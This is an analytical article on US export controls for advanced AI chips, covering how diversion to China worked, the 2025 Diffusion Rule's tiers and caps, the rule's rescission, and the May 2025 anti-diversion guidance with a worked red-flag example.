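# The AI Diffusion Rule, its 2025 rescission and the diversion of AI chips

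## How US chip controls worked before 2025, and how chips got round them

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China to keep them from advancing China's military modernisation and surveillance. These chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, do the calculations behind large AI models. But they are small and easy to resell, and restricting sales to one country achieves little if traders in another can buy them freely and send them on. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, partly to stop that trade. The Trump administration dropped it just before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Whether that was a mistake depends a good deal on how the older controls worked and how chips got past them.

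Five dates give the outline:

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, places the first broad controls on advanced AI chips bound for China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the performance limits, extends licensing to dozens of other countries and adds a worldwide requirement for Chinese-owned buyers.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the Diffusion Rule.
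- May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule and issues guidance in its place.
- November 2026: BIS formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and requires licences for five countries that it considers diversion risks.

### Licences, re-exports and transfers

An export licence is the government's permission to send a certain quantity of an item to a named recipient for a particular use. Most goods leave the United States without one. Whether an item on BIS's control list needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. BIS also announces in advance how it is inclined to decide applications. Under a "presumption of approval" it usually grants the licence unless it finds a problem, and under a "presumption of denial" it usually refuses.

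The US keeps jurisdiction over controlled chips after they have been exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) defines a re-export as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. If the item only passes through a country on its way elsewhere, the rule treats the shipment as a re-export to the final destination. The Bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. A Malaysian firm may therefore need US permission to sell its Nvidia servers to another company in Malaysia, and it does need permission to ship them to Shenzhen.

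BIS had only six export control officers to enforce its rules across East, South and Southeast Asia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper puts the bureau's 2024 enforcement budget at $55 million for all controlled products, not only chips. BIS therefore relies largely on exporters to screen their own customers and report anything suspicious.

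### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the main chip rule of October 2023, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip handles several number formats, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest result, and adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip.

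Nvidia's H100, the chip at the centre of most smuggling reports from 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800. Nvidia lists 3,958 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) for the SXM version at 8-bit precision. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that saves work by skipping zeros, but BIS counts only dense calculations. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, a specification sheet for its own cluster's chips, notes that the values without sparsity are half as large, which gives 1,979. The data sheet figure already includes the factor of 2, so multiplying by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same result.

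BIS added a second measure in 2023, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies. Without it, buyers could have combined many smaller chips that were each below the limit. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 came under the strictest controls if their density reached 5.92. The new limits also caught the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had been selling in China as compliant versions of its A100 and H100. According to Grunewald and Fist, the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its V3 and R1 models on H800s, and the chips it bought before October 2023 performed only 10 to 30 percent worse than the unrestricted versions.

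### Who needed a licence after October 2023

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. The October 2023 rule required a licence for the most powerful data-centre chips going to three of them: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). It exempted countries that also appear in groups A:5 or A:6, which are for closer partners. China is in D:5, along with 21 other countries according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way.

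The other half of the rule, the headquarters test, required sellers to get a licence to supply any company based in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent based there, wherever the chips were going. BIS explained that without the test, Chinese firms could set up cloud or data servers abroad and continue training AI models there. Outside the three country groups, the requirement applied only when the seller had "knowledge", at the time of export, re-export or transfer, that the chips were destined for such a company.

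| Destination | Buyer with no headquarters or parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Buyer with a headquarters or parent there |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other D:5 countries | Licence; presumption of denial | Licence; presumption of denial |
| D:1 and D:4 countries, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam | Licence; presumption of approval | Licence; presumption of denial |
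| Elsewhere, including Singapore and Malaysia | No licence | Licence, if the seller has "knowledge" |

The bottom row covers most of the world's economy, including Western Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Indonesia and Thailand. A trading company in Kuala Lumpur with Malaysian owners could order thousands of H100s, and BIS would receive no application to review. Sending those chips on to China still required a licence, which BIS would almost certainly have refused, but the scheme relied on the re-exporter to apply for one.

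BIS knew about the risk. In the same rule, it said it wanted to "further impair diversion channels through third countries", and it gave diversion as the reason for extending licence requirements to D:1 and D:4 countries. However, it chose to leave out the large Southeast Asian trading hubs.

### The diversion route

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user or place that its export was not authorised for. Chips can be diverted at many points in the supply chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how customers buy from Nvidia itself, from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or from resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the goods. They must make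 enquiries if they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Grunewald and Fist think these companies still have an incentive to know as little as possible about the final owner. Nvidia says illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

A typical diversion begins with a front company. Grunewald and Fist retell a 2024 case that the news site The Information reconstructed from interviews and procurement documents. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, and a broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address. On paper, this avoided both parts of the October 2023 rule, because the chips were going to Malaysia and the seller saw no Chinese parent company.

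The front company then orders from a server maker or a reseller. The seller normally has on file a purchase order and a statement from the buyer naming the end user and the end use. In a diversion, that statement is false. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as a weak safeguard on their own, since buyers can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

A very large order may bring an inspector. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks AI computing, notes that the Malaysian order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. The broker had rented space in a local data centre to house the chips in the meantime. Some weeks later the chips left for China. (US prosecutors alleged a more elaborate version in 2026, with dummy servers standing in for the ones already shipped.)

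For the last leg, smugglers need a freight forwarder, a firm that books transport and handles shipping documents. The forwarder may or may not know what it is carrying. Chinese sellers told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys. People in the trade told the Financial Times that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers or processors to Hong Kong and then over the border to Shenzhen. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, treats this stage as weak enough to justify preapproved logistics firms and digital waybills.

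Much of this account comes from smugglers who spoke to journalists, often under assumed names, and courts have tested little of it. Some official action is consistent with the account. In early 2025 Singapore charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million, alleging that they had misrepresented the final destination of equipment shipped to Malaysia.

### Lawful ways to reach the same chips

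Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without smuggling them. One way was remote access, in which a Chinese developer rents computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and the chips stay there. In 2023 BIS only asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible rules. As Epoch AI points out, such renting remained generally permissible, subject to restrictions on certain end uses and on sanctioned customers. In May 2025 BIS warned that cloud providers might need a licence to train AI models for Chinese customers if they knew that the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It issued a rule on remote access in November 2026.

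Purchases by subsidiaries are easier to confuse with diversion. The October 2022 controls applied to chips going to China, so the Singapore arm of a Chinese company could legally buy them for a data centre in Singapore. BIS cited reports of such purchases when it introduced the headquarters test, which required a licence for them from 17 November 2023. A Chinese-owned data centre in Southeast Asia is therefore not proof of a violation by itself, because the purchase's legality depends on when the owner bought the equipment and under what authorisation.

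### How many chips got through by the end of 2024

Customs records don't list smuggled chips, so every total is a modelled estimate. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50 percent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled to China in 2024. In their 2025 paper, their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. The main branch multiplies the number of vendors in China by the chips each one sells. They assumed 38 to 150 vendors, guided by the roughly 70 sellers that the Wall Street Journal had found, 25 of whom its reporters verified. They assumed each vendor sells 17 to 1,000 chips per month. In the second branch, they assumed that one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia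 act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. They gave a 75 percent probability to the main branch operating alone, 20 percent to both branches operating, and about 5 percent to the framework being wrong.

The estimate depends mostly on the assumed sales per vendor. The average across the press reports was about 200 chips per vendor per year, or 17 a month, at the very bottom of the range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips a year, compared with about 117,000 at the range's geometric midpoint of about 130 a month. The three biggest deals that the paper highlights, of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, total only 9,200. There is a case for assuming sales well above the reported average, because journalists may never learn of large professional operations, but the paper notes that reporters are more likely to hear about big orders than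 small ones. It also acknowledges that its model covers the ways smuggling could succeed more than the ways it could fail.

Their other evidence shows more clearly that a market existed than how large it was. They found 132 listings for controlled chips and servers on three Chinese online marketplaces, some of them probably fake. One Chinese start-up founder guessed that the country held more than 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips cost not much more than chips bought legally in the United States, whereas Epoch AI allows for resale at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

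If the 2024 estimate is right, smuggling supplied about 10 percent (range 1 to 40 percent) of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year. Lawful imports were large by comparison. In 2024 Nvidia reportedly shipped China a million H20s, weaker chips that it made to fit the export limits.

Epoch AI later estimated that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 66,000 to 440,000. It combined a count of vendors and sales inside China with a count of alleged diversions abroad, which it scaled up on the assumption that only about a quarter of cases come to light. The second count is a useful addition, although the assumed detection rate relies on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The first uses Grunewald and Fist's vendor numbers and sales volumes for 2024, which partly explains why Epoch's total is close to theirs. Smuggling of ten thousand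 chips or more in 2024 looks well supported. A figure above 100,000 is more likely than not on both models, but it depends heavily on sales that nobody has observed.

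## The case for the Diffusion Rule: tiers, caps and approved data centres

After BIS extended its licence requirements to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly to stop diversion, smuggling turned up in Southeast Asia. Supporters of the Diffusion Rule doubted that adding risky countries a few at a time could keep up with smugglers. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, predicted in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that controls on Southeast Asia would shift the trade again, perhaps to India or Latin America, and likened this approach to "whack-a-mole". The timing is weak evidence that the 2023 controls displaced smuggling, because Southeast Asia's data-centre boom would have attracted smugglers anyway. But the prediction is plausible, because a broker can register a front company almost anywhere.

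Supporters concluded that the licence requirement had to be worldwide. Anthropic, an American AI developer that competes with Chinese labs, argued this in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), citing China's frequent use of shell companies in third countries.

A worldwide licence requirement would still fail if BIS approved applications from convincing front companies, and the bureau had few staff to check them. The rule therefore also capped how much computing power most countries could receive. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls the caps "an admission of the practical limits of enforcement". With fewer spare chips available, fewer could be diverted to China even if BIS missed some of the fraud.

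The White House fact sheet published with the rule listed "thwarting smuggling" among the rule's purposes. The rule was also meant to keep the largest AI data centres in the US and allied countries, to draw other countries towards American technology and security standards, and to control exports of the most advanced closed models' weights (the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned). *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), published by the US policy research organisation RAND, described computing power as the means of achieving all these aims.

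The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the Biden administration to go ahead with the rule. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) thought the rule, though rigid, would probably have made significant progress in keeping leading AI technology from China. Like most of the arguments on either side, this is a forecast, because the rule's main requirements never took effect.

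### A licence for every country

The central provision of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export, re-export or transfer the most powerful data-centre chips "to or within any destination worldwide". BIS also extended its jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology to cover every destination. This mattered because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips.

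The new requirement replaced the headquarters test for these chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A company selling to Malaysia would have needed a licence unless it could show that an exception applied, so knowing little about the customer would no longer have helped it avoid one.

Each application had to include a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more chips than the order specified. Licences would normally last one year instead of the usual four, which made them harder to stockpile. Had the rule applied in 2024, BIS would have received the name of the Malaysian shell company that ordered 2,400 H100s before anything shipped, and officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy could have asked who owned it. Selling the servers to another Malaysian firm would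 also have required a licence. The application would still have relied largely on the buyer's documents, so officials would have had to notice that the buyer was lying.

BIS treated applications differently depending on the destination and where the buyer had its headquarters. Lawyers and analysts called the groups of countries Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, although the rule did not use those names.

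Tier 3 consisted of the D:5 countries and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them and for companies based there, wherever the chips were going.

Tier 1 consisted of 18 allies: the United Kingdom, eleven other European countries, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A company both located and headquartered in this group could buy any quantity of chips without a licence, but first had to sign a certificate promising not to pass them to anyone based outside the group without BIS's permission. The seller had to send BIS that certificate only if the buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

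CSIS infers that BIS chose allies whose re-export controls and enforcement resembled its own, which would explain why Poland and the Baltic states were left out. But traders had said that servers reached Hong Kong from Japan, among other places. A front company with a Japanese owner on paper could have kept buying freely, and the rule relied on the certificate and Japanese enforcement to stop it.

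Everyone else was in Tier 2. Chips could reach a Tier 2 country in four main ways:

| Route | Limit | H100 equivalent | What BIS received before shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year | About 1,700 | Notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | About 49,900 | An application with a purchase order |
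| National validated end user | 5.06 billion TPP per company per country by 2027 | About 320,000 | An application covering the company and its data centres |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one country, 25% outside Tier 1 in total | Depends on the company | An application, then 180 days' notice of each new data centre |

### Caps on each country

The table's conversions use the H100's TPP of 15,832, so the country allocation of 790 million TPP equals about 49,900 H100s. BIS would presume approval until its licences for a country reached that total, then refuse further applications. Chips exported before 2025 did not count. A government that gave the US suitable assurances could have its allocation doubled, to nearly 100,000 H100s, which gave governments a reason to police re-exports themselves. According to the White House, such arrangements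 would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the US.

The cap would have limited smuggling even if BIS never identified a smuggler. If every licensed chip in one Tier 2 country went on to China, the loss would stop at about 50,000 H100s over three years. But there were many Tier 2 countries, and just three allocations come to about 150,000 H100s, more than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. The cap would therefore have limited the damage from a single large hub such as Malaysia, but offered much less protection against smaller leaks in many places.

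### Approved data centres

On their own, the caps would have stopped large commercial data centres as well as smugglers. BIS therefore expanded its validated end user programme, under which data-centre owners that BIS has approved in advance can receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

The idea grew out of negotiations in the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) recounts how G42, an Emirati technology company, negotiated for months to get Nvidia chips and ended up divesting from Chinese firms, removing its Huawei equipment and partnering with Microsoft. US officials wanted a standard procedure that would secure similar commitments without a separate deal each time. They also wanted American cloud companies to act as gatekeepers, limiting diversion and remote access by China.

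Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could apply for universal status, which covered data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. Companies with this status could place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company that owned the equivalent of two million H100s could therefore put up to 140,000 in Malaysia and up to 500,000 across all Tier 2 countries.

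Companies headquartered outside Tier 3 could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time. Their limit rose each quarter, from about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 in 2027. BIS required a government-to-government arrangement before a Tier 2 company could qualify.

In return, owners accepted 19 sets of conditions, several of which match stages of the diversion route. To keep out front companies, BIS asked for details of an applicant's ties to Chinese government and military bodies. Owners had to report Chinese investors, except those with very small stakes in certain listed companies. BIS would also assess whether foreign interests could control the owner's management.

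The transport conditions addressed the risk of diversion through freight forwarders. An approved owner had to agree a shipping plan with its chip supplier, use vetted carriers, keep an unbroken record of who held the chips and count them on arrival. It had 30 days to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS.

After installation, the owner had to account for its chips at each facility twice a year, including any it had lost, scrapped, moved or resold. It could use them only at its own authorised sites, and could not transfer them to another company without separate permission. BIS could audit records and buildings, which would have made it riskier to fill racks with dummy servers. Detailed security rules also banned windows in server areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

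These conditions were much stronger than anything in the October 2023 controls, but they applied only to companies that volunteered, and a smuggler would have looked for a route with less scrutiny.

### The small-order exception

The rule made an exception for small orders. A Tier 2 buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips in a calendar year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country allocation. That limit is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, which Anthropic estimates would cost about $40 million. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of orders fell below the limit, many of them from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

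Suppose that ten unrelated parent companies in one country each bought up to the limit in 2025, 2026 and 2027:

10 companies × 3 years × 26.9 million TPP = 807 million TPP

The country allocation was 790 million in total processing performance (TPP). The ten companies would together have received about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than that allocation, without BIS reviewing any licence applications.

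The buyers would have to be unrelated, at least on paper, because BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent. A group's ten subsidiaries would share one allowance, however many sellers they used. The buyer also had to sign a certificate before the first shipment, stating that it had not used up its allowance and would not pass the chips to a prohibited user. The seller had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of the export, and to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP. Buyers had to report reaching the annual limit. The exception did not cover transfers within a country, so a local reseller could not use it to pass chips to the next firm.

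These safeguards would have made smuggling take more work. The 2024 Malaysian order of 2,400 H100s was too big for the exception, so the organisers would have had to add a second shell company with a different nominal owner or split the order over two years. To move 140,000 H100s through the exception in one year, smugglers would have needed at least 83 buyers with separate parents, each spending around $40 million. BIS would have had a certificate from each buyer, whereas under the October 2023 rule it might not have known about a buyer in Malaysia.

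But for larger shipments the rule required only advance notice, not an application. It set no waiting period between notifying BIS and shipping the chips, whereas an existing exception for certain less powerful chips required 25 days' notice. A buyer could also have split 1,700 H100s into nine shipments, each too small to require advance notice. BIS would then have received only the certificate, possibly after the chips had left, and the certificate's required wording did not include a quantity. A front company willing to lie about its owner would hardly have refused to sign it.

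The exception may have weakened controls in one respect. CSIS points out that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had needed a licence for any purchase since 2023, could now get small quantities without one. However, the rule is inconsistent on this point. The section on small orders excludes only Tier 3 destinations and buyers, but a general list of the exceptions available for these chips in D:1 and D:4 countries omits the small-order exception.

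Even some of the rule's supporters thought the limit was too high. Anthropic asked the government to lower it but did not propose a figure. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's public summary of its comment, warned that people could make multiple purchases just under the limit. One company could not have done so lawfully, because all its purchases in a year counted together, so the loophole required several companies, as the Carnegie Endowment described it. Carnegie's analysis proposed cutting the limit to about 300 H100s and doubling it in each of the next three years to keep pace with better chips. Over the first three years, a buyer could then have received 2,100 H100s instead of 5,100, and matching one country's allocation would have taken 24 companies instead of ten.

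The argument for a generous limit is mostly about BIS's workload. Every order above the limit requires a licence application, and reviewing applications from buyers such as universities leaves officials less time to investigate shell companies. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) endorsed the rule's security aims, but recommended that small quantities keep flowing easily and that the government match any revised design to its capacity to enforce it. Carnegie counters that the limit was well above what research and small-scale commercial use typically need. If so, BIS could have lowered it considerably without adding many applications. The lower limit seems the better choice, although smugglers could still have evaded it by using more front companies.

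### Honest buyers under the cap

The country allocation counted only licensed chips, so a smuggler using the small-order exception would not have reduced it. A Malaysian company openly building a large data centre would have needed licences, and each one it obtained would have left fewer chips for other buyers in Malaysia.

CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. The allocation would also have covered fewer chips as they improved, since 50,000 H100s have the same total processing performance (TPP) as about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 13,000 GB300s. This helps limit diversion because the amount of computing power that could leak stays fixed, but a company trying to keep up with its competitors would have fallen further behind every year.

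BIS answered that serious buyers could apply for validated status. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company that uses part of its country's allocation while it depends on licences. Once BIS approves the company as a national validated end user, it gets its own allocation and its new chips stop counting against the country's.

CSIS doubted that this would have been easy. Tier 2 applicants needed approval from four US departments and had to remove certain Chinese chips and networking equipment. Many had also borrowed heavily to build data centres that earned nothing while they waited, and CSIS expected some to lease their space to American cloud companies instead. That would have helped somewhat against smuggling, because the chips would have belonged to companies that BIS could audit.

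The 7 percent limit is harder to defend on these grounds. An approved cloud company would have had the same guards, records and inspections whether it kept 6 or 9 percent of its computing power in Malaysia. The Carnegie Endowment recommended dropping the limit, which it thought would have done little for national security given those requirements and the 25 percent ceiling.

### Knowing where the chips are

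Much of the rule depended on declarations about where chips would go, which cannot show where the chips are a year later. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* blamed "persistent enforcement failures" for the chips that had already reached China. It recommended location verification, a technical check that a chip is still roughly where its owner says it is.

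One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a message from a trusted server nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, since ordinary network delays could also explain it.

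BIS asked applicants for national validated status to describe how they could verify that chips had not left the country, and gave response times as an example. It did not ask the same of small-order buyers or ordinary licence holders. The government would therefore have known less about chips bought in small orders by unfamiliar companies than about chips in data centres whose owners had volunteered for inspection.

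Defenders could reply that the caps existed because BIS could not follow every chip. That is a fair answer for licensed exports, but not for the small-order exception, which had no national ceiling. For those orders, the rule depended on officials following up the notices they received. Anthropic asked for more money for BIS enforcement and monitoring for this reason. CSIS suggested automated tracking of computing power and early warnings of possible diversion.

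## The case for rescission, and the guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". None of these reasons concerns smuggling, which BIS addressed in separate guidance issued the same day. BIS also promised a replacement rule.

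The complaint about second-tier status had some merit, since Tier 2 included NATO members such as Poland and the Baltic states. The Commerce Department has not softened its view since. When the press reported in March 2026 that a similar system might return, the department called the old rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to the technology site 3DTested.

The law firm Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explained that the controls had in practice reverted to those of December 2024. A Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur could therefore go on buying H100s without a licence.

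### The companies that objected

The Carnegie Endowment called the administration's approach a reasonable short-term response to pressure, especially from American companies eager to open foreign markets. Those companies' aims differed. Nvidia opposed the whole rule, and Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, wrote in January 2025 that it would do nothing for US security and would weaken American competitiveness. Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, argued that the rule would give Chinese rivals much of the world market.

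In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the administration for a narrower change: drop the caps on Tier 2 countries but keep the security standards for data centres. That would have preserved most of the safeguards against diversion at approved sites, but removed the limit on how many chips could be diverted from a country if those safeguards failed.

### Would the caps have helped Huawei?

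The most serious argument against the caps was that they would send buyers to Huawei, the Chinese company that makes Ascend AI chips. A country that had used up its allocation would still want data centres. If it built them with Ascend chips, its engineers would write software for those chips, so it would probably buy more of them later, and the revenue would help Huawei improve its products. The US would also lose its say over security, because it could hardly demand inspections of a data centre that contained no American chips. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", warned in June 2025 that overly tight regulation could cede the market to China.

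All of this depends on Huawei having enough chips to sell. CSIS judged in February 2025 that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, and events have largely supported that. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei had tried for more than a year to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal. In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia only a couple of thousand processors. These were its second-best model, because it could not make enough of the better 910C.

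In August 2026 Huawei bid to supply the Egyptian government with 2,008 chips, roughly equal to a few hundred top Nvidia processors. The Diffusion Rule's small-order exception would have let one Egyptian buyer import about 450 of Nvidia's GB300s a year without a licence, so a project of that size would not have needed Huawei even under the rule's caps.

But Egypt chose something much bigger. According to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026), the US State Department tried to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, and in September Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre using Nvidia technology. At about two kilowatts per chip, the site could eventually run around 100,000 GB300s, compared with about 13,000 in an ordinary country allocation. Under the Diffusion Rule, its owner would have needed validated status to fill it. Opponents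 of the caps can fairly say that the rule would have made the American offer harder to deliver.

Malaysia is the best evidence that a government might choose Huawei. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million. It had signed nothing, and Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, notes that no foreign government had yet openly picked Chinese AI chips over American ones. Deccan Chronicle, which carried the Bloomberg story as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), reported that the project's aim was greater control over national data. Malaysia was considering Huawei even though the US had never enforced a cap on its purchases, so dropping the caps does not remove the attraction of a second supplier.

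Huawei is also trying to reach foreign users without selling them chips. On 30 November 2026, it began renting computing power from its newer Ascend 950 chips to customers outside China (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). Its regional cloud chief said it was considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026).

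Nobody can observe what a capped country would have done, but a large-scale switch to Huawei would have been unlikely in 2025 and 2026, because Huawei's shortage of chips would have limited its sales with or without the caps. The argument that caps would push countries toward Huawei is stronger for later years, when Huawei may have more chips to sell and governments would remember which supplier had rationed them.

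### Counting racks

Sacks also thought people exaggerated the danger of smuggling. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) quotes him telling a conference, "These are server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons." He said this made it easy to verify that they were where they should be. If so, an inspector could visit a data centre and count its racks, and the government would not need to license every large purchase in the world.

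This works best for big sites with known owners. Nvidia's newest systems fill a whole rack, and one missing rack out of a hundred is easy to notice. But H100s usually came eight to a server, in boxes of around 130 kilograms that a freight company could move separately. The Malaysian order of 2,400 H100s would have come in about 300 such boxes, and the prospect of a visit from Nvidia staff did not stop the order.

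Inspectors would need to come back, preferably without warning, and check serial numbers as well as racks. They would also need to know where to go, and without licence applications, BIS often had to get the buyer's name and address from the seller or an informant. Physical checks could replace some of the Diffusion Rule's paperwork, but only if someone had a duty to report where the chips went.

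### What guidance can do

The three documents of 13 May created no general licence requirement. They rely mainly on "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. The law firm Hughes Hubbard notes that this definition matters to all three. In most of the world, the headquarters test also depended on the seller's "knowledge". By publishing the warning signs, BIS made it harder for a seller who ignored them to claim ignorance. A seller who follows the guidance and is still deceived is in a much better position.

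### Eleven red flags and one order

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) directly targets smuggling. It lists 11 red flags and seven checks that sellers should make, especially on new customers outside a group of close US partners.

A hypothetical order shows how they work. In June 2025, a Malaysian company called Meranti Compute orders 250 servers containing 2,000 H100s from a Californian manufacturer. Meranti was founded in 2024 and plans to rent out computing power. It gives a law firm's address as its own, wants the servers delivered to a leased hall in Johor, and belongs to a holding company whose shareholders it will not name.

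| Red flag | Meranti's order |
|---|---|
| Customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Yes; it did not exist |
| Customer received some before then, and many more afterwards | No |
| Home address, with an order too big for personal use | No |
| Little online presence, or suspicious differences between language versions of its website | Yes; it has a single web page |
| Unknown installation address, or unclear location of headquarters or parent | Yes; the owners are unknown |
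| Recipient's business would not normally need many chips, such as a freight forwarder | No; the data centre is the recipient |
| Address matches or resembles that of a party on US restricted lists | No match |
| End user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Yes |
| Buyer is in a country that already requires a licence | No |
| Data centre cannot confirm enough power, cooling or space | Yes; the hall has 1 megawatt and the servers need about 2.5 |
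| Cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Yes; Meranti will not say |

Six of the 11 apply. The manufacturer should now ask for a copy of Meranti's business licence, the location of its ultimate parent's headquarters, and a signed certificate naming the end user and end use. It should tell Meranti that sending the servers on to China would require a licence. It should also get a written statement from the data centre that Meranti may operate there and that the hall can run the servers. BIS describes a site visit or an independent audit as best practice.

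If the parent is Chinese, the manufacturer needs a licence, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. If Meranti refuses to answer, the refusal may be a red flag, and the manufacturer should hold the order or take the matter to BIS. But if the answers look satisfactory, the manufacturer can ship the servers without telling BIS.

A better-prepared smuggler would avoid most of the flags on the list by buying an older company, building a proper website, naming a Malaysian owner and renting a bigger hall. The organisers of the 2024 order did several of these things. The list should therefore catch careless front companies more reliably than professional ones. Honest companies will also trigger some flags, since the first applies to any AI cloud company founded after October 2022.

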